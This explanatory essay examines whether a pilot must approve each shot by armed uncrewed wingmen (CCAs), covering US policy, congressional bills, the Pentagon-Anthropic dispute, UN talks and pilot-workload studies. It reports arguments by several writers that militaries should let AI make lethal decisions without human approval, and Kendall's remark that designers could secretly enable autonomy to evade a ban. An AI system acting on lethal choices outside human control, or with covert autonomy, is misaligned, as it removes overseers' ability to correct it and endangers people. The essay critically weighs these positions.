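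Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book, also predicts that nobody can stop lethal autonomy or slow it much. He thinks a ban would be very easy to evade because the difference between human control and full autonomy is a trigger, probably a digital switch in a modern weapon, and a designer can secretly let the software close it. He would rather hold people accountable. In 2024 he could not say who should be responsible for a CCA's mistakes, but he now proposes that designers, testers, buyers, operators and political leaders all have a legal duty to ensure that the weapon follows the law of war. He also suggests that a designated official certify the weapon, much as officials certify that an aircraft is safe to fly.

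Kendall has been a vice president of Raytheon and a director of Leidos, according to his publisher, Simon & Schuster. Both companies sell to the military, although he made the same argument while in government.

*Beyond Belief*, by Hill and Gerras (2024) of the Army War College, makes the plainest recommendation, which is that the United States should develop military AI that "independently makes lethal decisions". They write that ethical concerns should not limit its development, partly because such concerns have rarely stopped armies from adopting terrible weapons. They prefer to govern a weapon's use after it has spread.

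James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the strongest prediction of anyone cited here. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he writes that any force that keeps humans "in the loop, or, for that matter, on the loop, will lose". He is describing a war between AI systems that match people at every cognitive task, or at least at those fighting requires, with thousands of swarms of thousands of drones each. That is far from two CCAs carrying a couple of missiles each. Lacey also still gives people a role. He wants them to decide whether to start a war. In his extreme form of judgment before launch, staff officers would also write a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, that governs everything the machines do afterward.

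David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan predict in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it* that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They also advise armed forces to treat autonomy as a "command-design problem", with new doctrine and units, according to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*.

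Other writers mainly make forecasts. In *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), Heins, then an Air Force major at the Naval War College, wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "seem inevitable". In the CSIS proposal to redefine autonomous weapons, Bondar and Mande expect that targeting software will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. According to Lacey, a paper published by Scale AI describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in the answer. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, only raised the issue, asking at what point the human becomes "an impediment", as quoted in Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019).

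A correct forecast that armed forces will remove humans from the decision is not necessarily a reason to remove them. Hill and Gerras warn against confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it", and it is just as easy to confuse "they will do it" with "they should". The argument's last premise also does not always hold. A rule often required American crews over North Vietnam to see an aircraft before firing, which shows that armed forces sometimes accept a slower way of shooting, though they are probably less willing to when they expect it to lose them the whole war.

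### What China and Russia have built and said

The second premise holds only if an enemy lets machines decide. China has the aircraft to attempt this. At its September 2025 parade it showed four of what appear to be five types of CCA, according to the analyst J. Michael Dahm in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*. Two looked like copies of the American XQ-58 and the Australian MQ-28. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* reported estimates from satellite images that two larger uncrewed fighters were about the size of the crewed J-10. However, a parade does not prove that an aircraft works, and Army Recognition's *New collaborative drones emerge as China's tool to strengthen interoperability* notes that some of these may have been prototypes or mock-ups.

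The GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, is further along. In *How China's GJ-11 'Sharp Sword' UAV is poised for crucial roles*, Liu describes it as in service. The Chinese air force has released video of it flying in formation with two crewed fighters, a J-20 and a J-16D. Air Data News' *China showcases GJ-11 stealth drone flying in formation with J-20 and J-16D* says it is unclear whether the drone was flying itself or someone on the ground was controlling it.

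Any claim about who would decide to fire is inference. Defense Mirror's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China's V-Day Parade* quotes Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese military commentator, as saying that the new air superiority drones rely less on remote control and more on "autonomous decision-making". This is the best public hint, but he may have meant decisions about targets or about turning, climbing and keeping formation. American companies use much the same language to describe aircraft that need a pilot's permission to shoot.

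Russia's best-known equivalent is the S-70 Okhotnik, a large flying wing that flew alongside a crewed Su-57 fighter in 2019. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control of it. If so, Russia chose to destroy an expensive aircraft rather than let it fly on alone, most obviously to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The episode suggests that losing the control link is a real problem for such aircraft, and that Russia had not solved it by then.

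Neither China nor Russia has publicly said that it will let aircraft choose their own targets. At the Geneva talks in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. One of its criteria for such a weapon was that it could not be stopped once started, so a CCA with a working recall command would fall outside the ban. Russia said at the same talks in 2022 that people should keep control over such weapons, but that each state should choose the form of control, which need not be direct. That is fairly close to what the United States means by "appropriate". None of these positions would prevent a government from fielding the machine that the second premise describes, or is evidence that one has done so.

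### Making the decision earlier

One reply, in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), is that seconds matter but a person doesn't have to use them to make a decision. The article is by Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company and so has a commercial interest. In their example, which resembles Horowitz's bomber-hunting CCA, a commander authorizes a system to attack armored vehicles for one hour within set boundaries, with confidence thresholds and a way to abort.

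On the Navy's Aegis system, the commander already chooses in advance among four levels of autonomy for each kind of expected threat, depending partly on where the ship is, according to War on the Rocks. A CCA could have similar settings. Before takeoff, a commander might let it fire by itself at incoming missiles, require a pilot's approval for aircraft, and forbid any shot near an airline route. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* adds that a commander who orders "weapons free", which normally permits fire at anything not identified as friendly, would be responsible for the consequences, as with human-operated interceptors.

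This answers the third premise fairly well, because a force that approved the shot an hour ago does not have to wait for approval. But it concedes much of the necessity argument. When a commander approves a class of aircraft, nobody decides on the individual shot, although the Air Force promised in July that a person would.

### Friendly fire and escalation

Keeping a person who can stop a shot may also help a force win. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, an essay for RealClear, calls the preference for a human on the loop "more than a normative one". The Iraq war offers some evidence that this preference can be practical. In 2003, Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. According to Wesley and Poynton's summary, a Pentagon review blamed a chain of failures that included poor identification,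 confusing displays and the operators' trust in the system. Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the jet. The coalition therefore lost a working radar as well as the three crew members.

The Patriot's friendly fire doesn't clearly support either camp, because the system had operators. Hayhurst and colleagues write that too much trust had made it autonomous in practice. The friendly fire is therefore evidence against shooting quickly on weak identification, but it doesn't prove that a person would have prevented it. They also point out that Chinese strategists plan to "hide the real and inject the false". Such an enemy could easily trick a side that shoots as soon as its software classifies a target as hostile into wasting missiles or firing on its friends. A pilot who sees only the same false data would be fooled too, but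 one with another source might not be.

Speed also creates risks before a war starts. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) grants that letting machines run the battlefield would bring clear competitive advantages, but warns that giving up effective control could be catastrophic. Close encounters between American and Chinese aircraft are an obvious danger. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the two governments settled the matter without either side firing. If an armed CCA had been escorting that plane with permission to defend it, software would have had to judge whether a fighter passing within a few meters was attacking. Lacey himself would leave the decision to start a war to humans, citing false alarms that nearly led to nuclear war, and firing on the Chinese fighter would have come close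 to making that decision.

### Expectations that come true

The remaining reply is that countries could all give up human approval without wanting to, if each acts on the fear that others will. The CNAS article describes Chinese military academics speculating about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. Lacey now uses the same phrase to argue that Americans must prepare for it. Kendall reports that officials from several democracies have said they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled countries will.

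Whether that is a trap or simply good sense depends on what the first side to drop approval would gain. Suppose the United States values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | China keeps human approval | China drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps human approval** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States drops it** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China drops approval, keeping it is worth 3(1 − *p*) to the United States, and dropping it is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Keeping it is better when *p* is below one half. If China's values are the same and each government thinks the other will probably drop approval, both will drop it. Their predictions will have been correct, but each will get 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had kept approval.

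If the 2 were a 4, meaning that moving first brings a decisive advantage, dropping approval would be better at every value of *p*, and no reassurance would help. Those who argue that dropping approval is necessary mostly assume a value near 4. Friendly fire, deception, accidental escalation and any doubt about how well the software identifies targets are reasons to think the value may be closer to 2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the disagreement is partly about whether China will drop human approval and partly about how much the United States would gain by doing so first.

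Kendall's point about the switch makes *p* hard to lower, since inspectors could not easily confirm that a person still has to close it. A Chinese analyst watching an American CCA fire a missile has the same difficulty as an American watching the parade in Beijing. Wesley and Poynton conclude that "unilateral restraint is not arms control". Still, governments sometimes reassure each other without inspections. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agreement was easier there because neither country stood to gain much by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and no similar statement covers a missile fired from an uncrewed jet.

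## The view that law should require a human decision

The Air Force made its promise about weapons release in a press release, and Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon order. The secretary of defense can rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary can waive senior review, without a vote in Congress. Some lawmakers, lawyers and campaigners therefore want a statute or treaty to require the human role. Their cause gained attention in 2026, when the Pentagon had a dispute with an AI company over autonomous weapons and the president ordered a new version of the directive. Two congressional committees responded, but neither response would clearly require a pilot to approve each shot by a CCA.

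### Why a directive may not be enough

The main argument for a law is that the Pentagon can change the current rule on its own, as it did in 2023 when it loosened the exemptions from senior review. It must now notify Congress of changes and waivers, but can do so afterward. Lawmakers who object can then hold hearings, cut funds or pass a law. If the standard were law, the Pentagon would have to persuade Congress before lowering it.

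A statute might also reduce the risk that the United States and China each drop human approval because they expect the other to. Chinese planners have little reason to rely on a press release, but they could read an American law and would notice if Congress repealed it. They still could not check whether the software in a CCA complied, so the law would probably reassure them only modestly.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, would write the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons into law once they are issued, which would make them durable whatever they contain. Senator Mark Kelly wants to put the 2023 standard into law before the Pentagon can weaken it. A CCA pilot's duties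 could differ a lot depending on which version Congress adopts.

Michael Horowitz, who thinks a commander can exercise judgment before launch, is less sure that legislation would work. He notes growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. Enforcement would be hard under any president. If the Air Force broke a law on human judgment by fielding a CCA, it is unclear who could sue, and much of the evidence would be secret. Congress would mostly have to rely on its control of the budget.

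### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It later asked the companies to permit use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the request reportedly followed questions from Anthropic about how the military was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company might try to restrict that use.

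Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected to them because, he said, today's most advanced general-purpose AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His objection would disappear if a later model passed demanding enough tests, whereas someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill would still object. Frank Kendall similarly says that AI should decide once it does so better than people.

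The Pentagon's position also has some force, since it is odd for a supplier to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on March 9. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26, but on April 8 an appeals court denied its request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

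There is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. The CCA's mission software comes from other companies, so Amodei's doubts do not directly apply to it. A narrow program that classifies radar tracks could be more or less reliable at that task than a general-purpose model, and only testing the program would show which.

The dispute matters for CCAs mainly because, as Nguyen points out, it did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress gets to set the limits. Anthropic could restrict only its own products, and the Pentagon turned to other vendors, so a limit that depends on one supplier's contract lasts only until the customer finds another.

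### The June memorandum and the Gallego letter

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, so that it keeps up with AI and respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the directive's human judgment clause or order its removal. Officials could presumably comply with a change as small as shortening some paperwork or as large as abolishing senior review.

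The rest of the memorandum can be read either way. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official might count senior review as one. They must also ensure that AI is controllable, meaning that someone can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. A recall command might meet this requirement for a CCA even if nobody approved its shots.

Another clause seems to respond to the Anthropic dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. If a CCA's software supplier doubted that its product could tell friend from enemy, it could warn the Air Force but could not switch off the function without the government's approval.

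Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the update may relax the rules for lower-risk systems while keeping "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the 2023 directive has no such requirements. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and welcomes its emphasis on accountable commanders. However, the memorandum's paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention mistaken attacks.

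A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace (Gallego 2026). An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. The concern about bases applies well to CCAs because the Air Force is practicing how to operate them from dispersed locations, some of them presumably in allied countries.

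Gallego asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He wanted answers by June 26, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. In the letter, he defended the testing, limits on area and means of termination that the 2023 text already provides, but he did not ask for a person to approve each shot.

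### After the September deadline

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update before the 90 days ended on September 3 or in the three months since, so there are no new clauses to compare with the 2023 text. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a version and kept it internal. The second seems less likely, since the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, but it is possible because the secretary has to notify only the defense committees of a change.

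The annual review may matter more than the missed date. The first directive lasted ten years before its main revision. If the Pentagon now reconsiders the text every year, the standard could change three or four times before the Air Force has the 150 CCAs it wants by the end of the decade. Frequent changes would help officials correct mistakes as they learn how the aircraft behave, but they also strengthen the case for a statute, because pilots and manufacturers could not count on any safeguard lasting.

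### What the bills would require of a CCA pilot

Congress's main opportunity to legislate on this is the National Defense Authorization Act, a policy bill it passes nearly every year. Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* the day before Trump signed the memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee then adopted a version of it as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

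The Arms Control Association reported that the committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but also incorporates substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the text, so the idea of some statutory rule has support in both parties. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the text's central prohibition, on lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

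The House Armed Services Committee would leave more to the Pentagon. Its draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the secretary a year from enactment to revise the directive and lists subjects the revision must cover. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote a further clause on command responsibility in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed a separate rule for the House bill in her *Amendment to H.R. 8800*.

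| Proposal | Operative words | What it would mean for a CCA pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | An ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system" | The pilot or a commander must be able to oversee the CCA and, where its design makes this appropriate, stop it |
| Senate committee's bill | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Someone must exercise judgment, though possibly before takeoff |
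| House committee's bill | "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" | The Air Force must be able to identify who authorized, supervised and could end the attack |
| Tokuda's amendment | "human approval of the decision to operate such weapon or weapon system" | Someone must approve using the CCA, but not necessarily each target |

The word "or" in Kelly's definition might allow a pilot who can only watch. The bill separately calls for a means of intervening, but it attaches the phrase "when appropriate given system design" to supervision, intervention and manual control under jamming, and requires all three only as far as practicable. A manufacturer could therefore build a CCA that nobody could recall and argue that a recall function did not suit the design. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override the memorandum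 by keeping people in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That is true only if a commander's decision before takeoff counts as part of that chain.

Kelly's bill is stricter about testing. Before the services could field a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic weapons trials, would have to certify it. A CCA that always had a supervisor might not need certification, but one that could keep choosing targets after losing its link presumably would. An independent team would try to defeat the weapon with jamming and false signals, and the Pentagon would have to retest it after any significant software update.

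The bill would also require operators to take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, so that they could still do it when the software failed. It would protect them from reprisal for reporting an unreliable aircraft or a confusing display. The CCA would have to record the targeting data and the operator's actions, which would make it much easier to discover if a squadron was approving every request in half a second.

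According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill requires that weapons allow supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate an attack. If the final text kept those requirements without Kelly's qualifiers, it would go well beyond the directive. It would probably outlaw the missile Horowitz imagines, which nobody can override after launch, and might outlaw a CCA that kept attacking after it lost contact. Both could probably remain legal if the text included the qualifiers.

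The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, and the committee used similar language. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

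The House draft would also go further by covering AI that supports or recommends an attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Software that labels a track hostile would need its own rules even if a pilot approved every shot. This would help close the gap that Bondar and Mande identified, in which the CCA looks semi-autonomous because other software picks its targets. But the draft's requirements on intervention need only be "realistic and combat-effective," which would let the Pentagon decide that very little intervention is realistic in a dogfight.

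Another Democratic proposal, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, may contain the most useful clause for CCAs. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on June 8 to keep autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, according to The Debrief. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) would write the directive's definition of a target group into law, so the Pentagon could no longer edit its own definitions to make "any fighter of this type" count as a group that a pilot had selected. In July, Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* proposed to require by law, with exceptions, human oversight of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled weapons.

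To make the Air Force's July promise binding, Congress would need plainer language, such as a rule that no weapon may leave an uncrewed aircraft until an operator has selected its target and approved the launch. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed comes closer to such a rule than either committee's text.

#### Where the defense bill stands

The House committee approved its bill 44 to 12 on June 4, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 about a week later, according to MeriTalk. Kelly voted against the bill despite his amendment, because of the bill's cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. The Senate committee reported *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) to the full Senate on June 15 with a section on human oversight of the use of force. Senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill on July 23, according to BillTrack50.

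On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add safeguards. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Both chambers have to agree on one text, which could drop any of these provisions, and Trump would then have to sign limits on a policy he has told the Pentagon to rewrite. Congress could also restrict money for particular weapons through the separate defense spending bill, but in mid-November that was only a Senate Appropriations Committee draft.

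### The UN talks and a rule on human control

A treaty could bind other countries as well. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

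The decision therefore places no duty on a CCA pilot today. Even a binding text finished in late 2028 would apply only to countries that joined it, and the United States would need the consent of two-thirds of its Senate to join. The Air Force will probably have many CCAs in service before any treaty could affect them.

Campaigners generally want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed similar rules since 2021. Its proposal would limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, keep such weapons away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time.

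Under rules like these, a pilot could still order a CCA to shoot one track or a particular flight. An order to shoot any fighter of a given type inside a box for 15 minutes might also comply, if airliners stayed out of the box and the pilot could call off the attack. If the link failed, the CCA would have to hold its fire because nobody could intervene. An enemy could therefore stop CCAs from firing by jamming the link, which is probably the strongest military objection to such a rule. Campaigners can answer that nobody can correct the mistakes of a jammed aircraft.

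A treaty that required human control until impact could outlaw homing missiles such as the AIM-120, and few air forces would accept that. A workable rule for air combat would have to require the human decision no later than weapons release. Drafters would also have to settle whether a crewed fighter counts as a person or an object, which the directive's word "materiel" leaves unclear. The fighter would probably count as an object, since campaigners mostly worry about weapons whose sensors pick out people.

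### Delay, rigidity and the law that already applies

The administration objects to more rules mainly because they would cause delay. In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says that competitors have kept deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. In a January strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth went further and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

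Delay could also make a CCA less safe. Suppose engineers issue a significant software update every month, and the testing office takes three months to certify each one. Pilots would always fly with software at least three months old, and an update awaiting certification might fix a fault in recognizing friendly aircraft. A backlog is a real risk because the Senate committee wants to give the testing office more work while the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hiring more testers would be a better remedy than reducing testing, but Congress would have to fund it.

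Others worry that a law would be too rigid. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, favors legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A statute that required approval of every shot could be sensible for two CCAs with two missiles each but unworkable for a later force of hundreds. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let a detailed law expire after one or two years, which would force lawmakers to reconsider it. That would answer much of the objection, though a rule that lapses so soon would not reassure pilots or other governments for long. The objection also applies little to writing a definition into law, since "a flight of four aircraft" will mean much the same thing in ten years.

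Opponents can also argue that a new law is unnecessary because the law of war already binds whoever orders or carries out an attack. Horowitz thinks the right way to govern military AI is to keep people responsible and accountable, and the chain of command exists to do that. This is a good reply to the claim that no law governs CCAs. But existing law governs how carefully people must decide to use force, and does not clearly require anyone to choose the particular aircraft a CCA destroys.

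## Whether one pilot can judge shots for several armed aircraft

A rule that calls for a human decision assumes that the person is in a position to make it. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, gave some reason to doubt this at a training and simulation conference on December 1, 2026. He said that cognitive load already overwhelms operators, and that the Air Force risks "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything (Trevithick 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants deciding what to shoot to feel as simple as using a phone without thinking about the electronics inside.

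In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, had sounded much more confident. He said pilots could control more CCAs than the service had expected, with fairly simple software, because their workload had fallen. The exact number was classified. The same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive said an F-35 could already control eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. It is unclear how many the Air Force now plans for.

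The two generals may not disagree. Kunkel was talking about making use of the aircraft, and Cropsey about the person "responsible for making lethal decisions". Sending eight aircraft to eight places is a different job from judging eight shots, and doing the first well is weak evidence that a pilot can do the second.

### What the pilot has to know

Before approving a shot, a pilot needs to know what evidence there is that the track is hostile, whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on that evidence, who else is near the missile's path, and whether anything has changed since the software proposed the shot. A pilot who already knows where the airliners are and which friendly jets are late does not have to find out again for each target, so the second judgment in a fight should take less work than the first. However, the pilot still has to check the identification of each target separately,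 and if two CCAs 50 kilometers apart each propose one, the identifications may come from different sensors.

The pilot must also fly a fighter, which means watching its fuel, radar and missile warnings, talking on the radio, keeping clear of other aircraft and perhaps avoiding a missile. A hard turn can make it difficult even to touch the right part of a tablet. The number of CCAs a pilot can direct depends on how much attention these tasks leave.

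### The span of control formula

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can run at once "fan-out", which is the same thing as span of control. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated it by dividing the time a robot works usefully after a command by the time a person needs to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a closely related version:

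number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a vehicle before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then takes to restore acceptable performance, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and sending the command.

Suppose a CCA can fly for 60 seconds without the pilot's attention and then needs 20 seconds of it. During those 60 seconds, the pilot can attend to three other aircraft, so the formula gives 60/20 + 1 = 4 aircraft.

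That assumes the pilot turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help. In practice an aircraft may have to wait, either because the pilot is busy with another one or because the pilot has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the denominator:

number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the result falls to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, or two whole aircraft. This is presented as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many a person will manage.

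Even the fan-out limit may be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models, and both overestimated how many robots people could handle. They argue that neglect time confuses how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. A pilot who does not trust a CCA might check on it every 15 seconds even though it could safely fly alone for 60. Olsen and Wood had similarly noticed two decades earlier that their users kept stepping in before the robots needed them.

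#### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the time the pilot spends flying and fighting in their own jet. In the example without waiting, each CCA takes 20 of every 80 seconds, so four take all of the pilot's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit leaves 56 seconds for all tasks, enough for 2.8 CCAs. If the pilot's own jet takes 40 seconds, only 16 remain, too few for one CCA. The times are invented, but they show how much the pilot's other work can reduce the number of CCAs one pilot can handle.

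The formula also uses averages, so a pilot who is briefly overloaded might appear to have plenty of spare time over an hour. Requests to shoot are likely to come in bunches, because enemy aircraft fly in formations. Suppose four CCAs each propose a target at the same moment, and each proposal takes 20 seconds to judge and expires after 30. The pilot can judge one properly and has ten seconds left for another. The remaining two either expire or are approved without thought.

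The formula is most misleading when applied to judgment. If a pilot stops looking at the evidence and simply approves each request, cutting the interaction time from 20 seconds to 2, the formula gives 31 aircraft instead of 4. That might be a real gain in efficiency when a robot needs a new route, but when the request is for a missile launch, the pilot is no longer contributing anything to the decision. A claim that one pilot can control eight CCAs is therefore evidence that the pilot can judge their shots only if it includes a measure of how often the pilot judges them correctly.

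### Experiments with pilots and several aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula in an experiment that included weapons, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Twelve people, most of them officers or student officers, supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The level of automation varied, and in the most automated version the software armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Counting waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones a person could handle by 36 percent in that version and by up to 67 percent in the others. Even a supervisor who only has to veto actions can therefore fall behind.

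Most of the waiting happened because people didn't notice that a drone needed their attention. The software suggested ways for one group to spread out its busy periods, but that group became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that it lost track of the aircraft. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and none of the participants had to fly a jet at the same time.

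In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), forty French military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, flew a simulated fighter at low altitude for 15 minutes in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds while they flew, a display showed them a target that a drone had supposedly proposed, with a statement about where it lay relative to another object. They had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were correct.

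In the first flight, the participants were wrong about half of the time, no better than chance. Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at a computer, making 160 practice judgments with feedback. The next day their error rate was 25 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who had not trained. They also answered faster, in about 6 seconds instead of 7.5.

An error rate of one in four after training is not reassuring, because one request every 90 seconds is a light load and nobody was shooting at these crews. But the task was an unfamiliar spatial puzzle rather than a decision about whether an aircraft was hostile, and the training lasted 45 minutes, less than a real course would. Hurault and colleagues also did not compare these crews with people who judged the same proposals without flying, so it is impossible to tell how many of the errors came from the flying and how many from the puzzle.

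Their questionnaire results may be more useful to the Air Force. Crews' ratings of their workload fell by about the same amount whether or not they had trained, but only the trained crews became much more accurate. A pilot's report that the workload feels manageable is therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested a setup closer to the American plan. They work for CAE, a simulation and training company that also paid for the study. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots with about 1,600 flight hours on average, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. Participants had to attack enemy air defense radars and leave decoys alone. For each of five tracks, the tablet showed the software's confidence score that the target was real, and participants were to treat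 a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack.

In some missions, the researchers made most or all of the scores wrong. Participants then identified fewer tracks correctly and followed the recommendations less often, so they had partly noticed the errors. They could check a score against data from each CCA's sensors, and the simulator showed them after each decision whether they had been right. A pilot in a war might not find out for days, if ever. An extra task, avoiding fishing boats that turned out to be hostile, had no clear effect on performance, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that it was too easy.

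In another simulator study, described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced fighter pilots watched four CCAs for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. This is encouraging if the fault is a broken sensor on one aircraft, because the pilot can keep using the rest. But if all four run the same software, a strange decision by one should probably make the pilot warier of them all.

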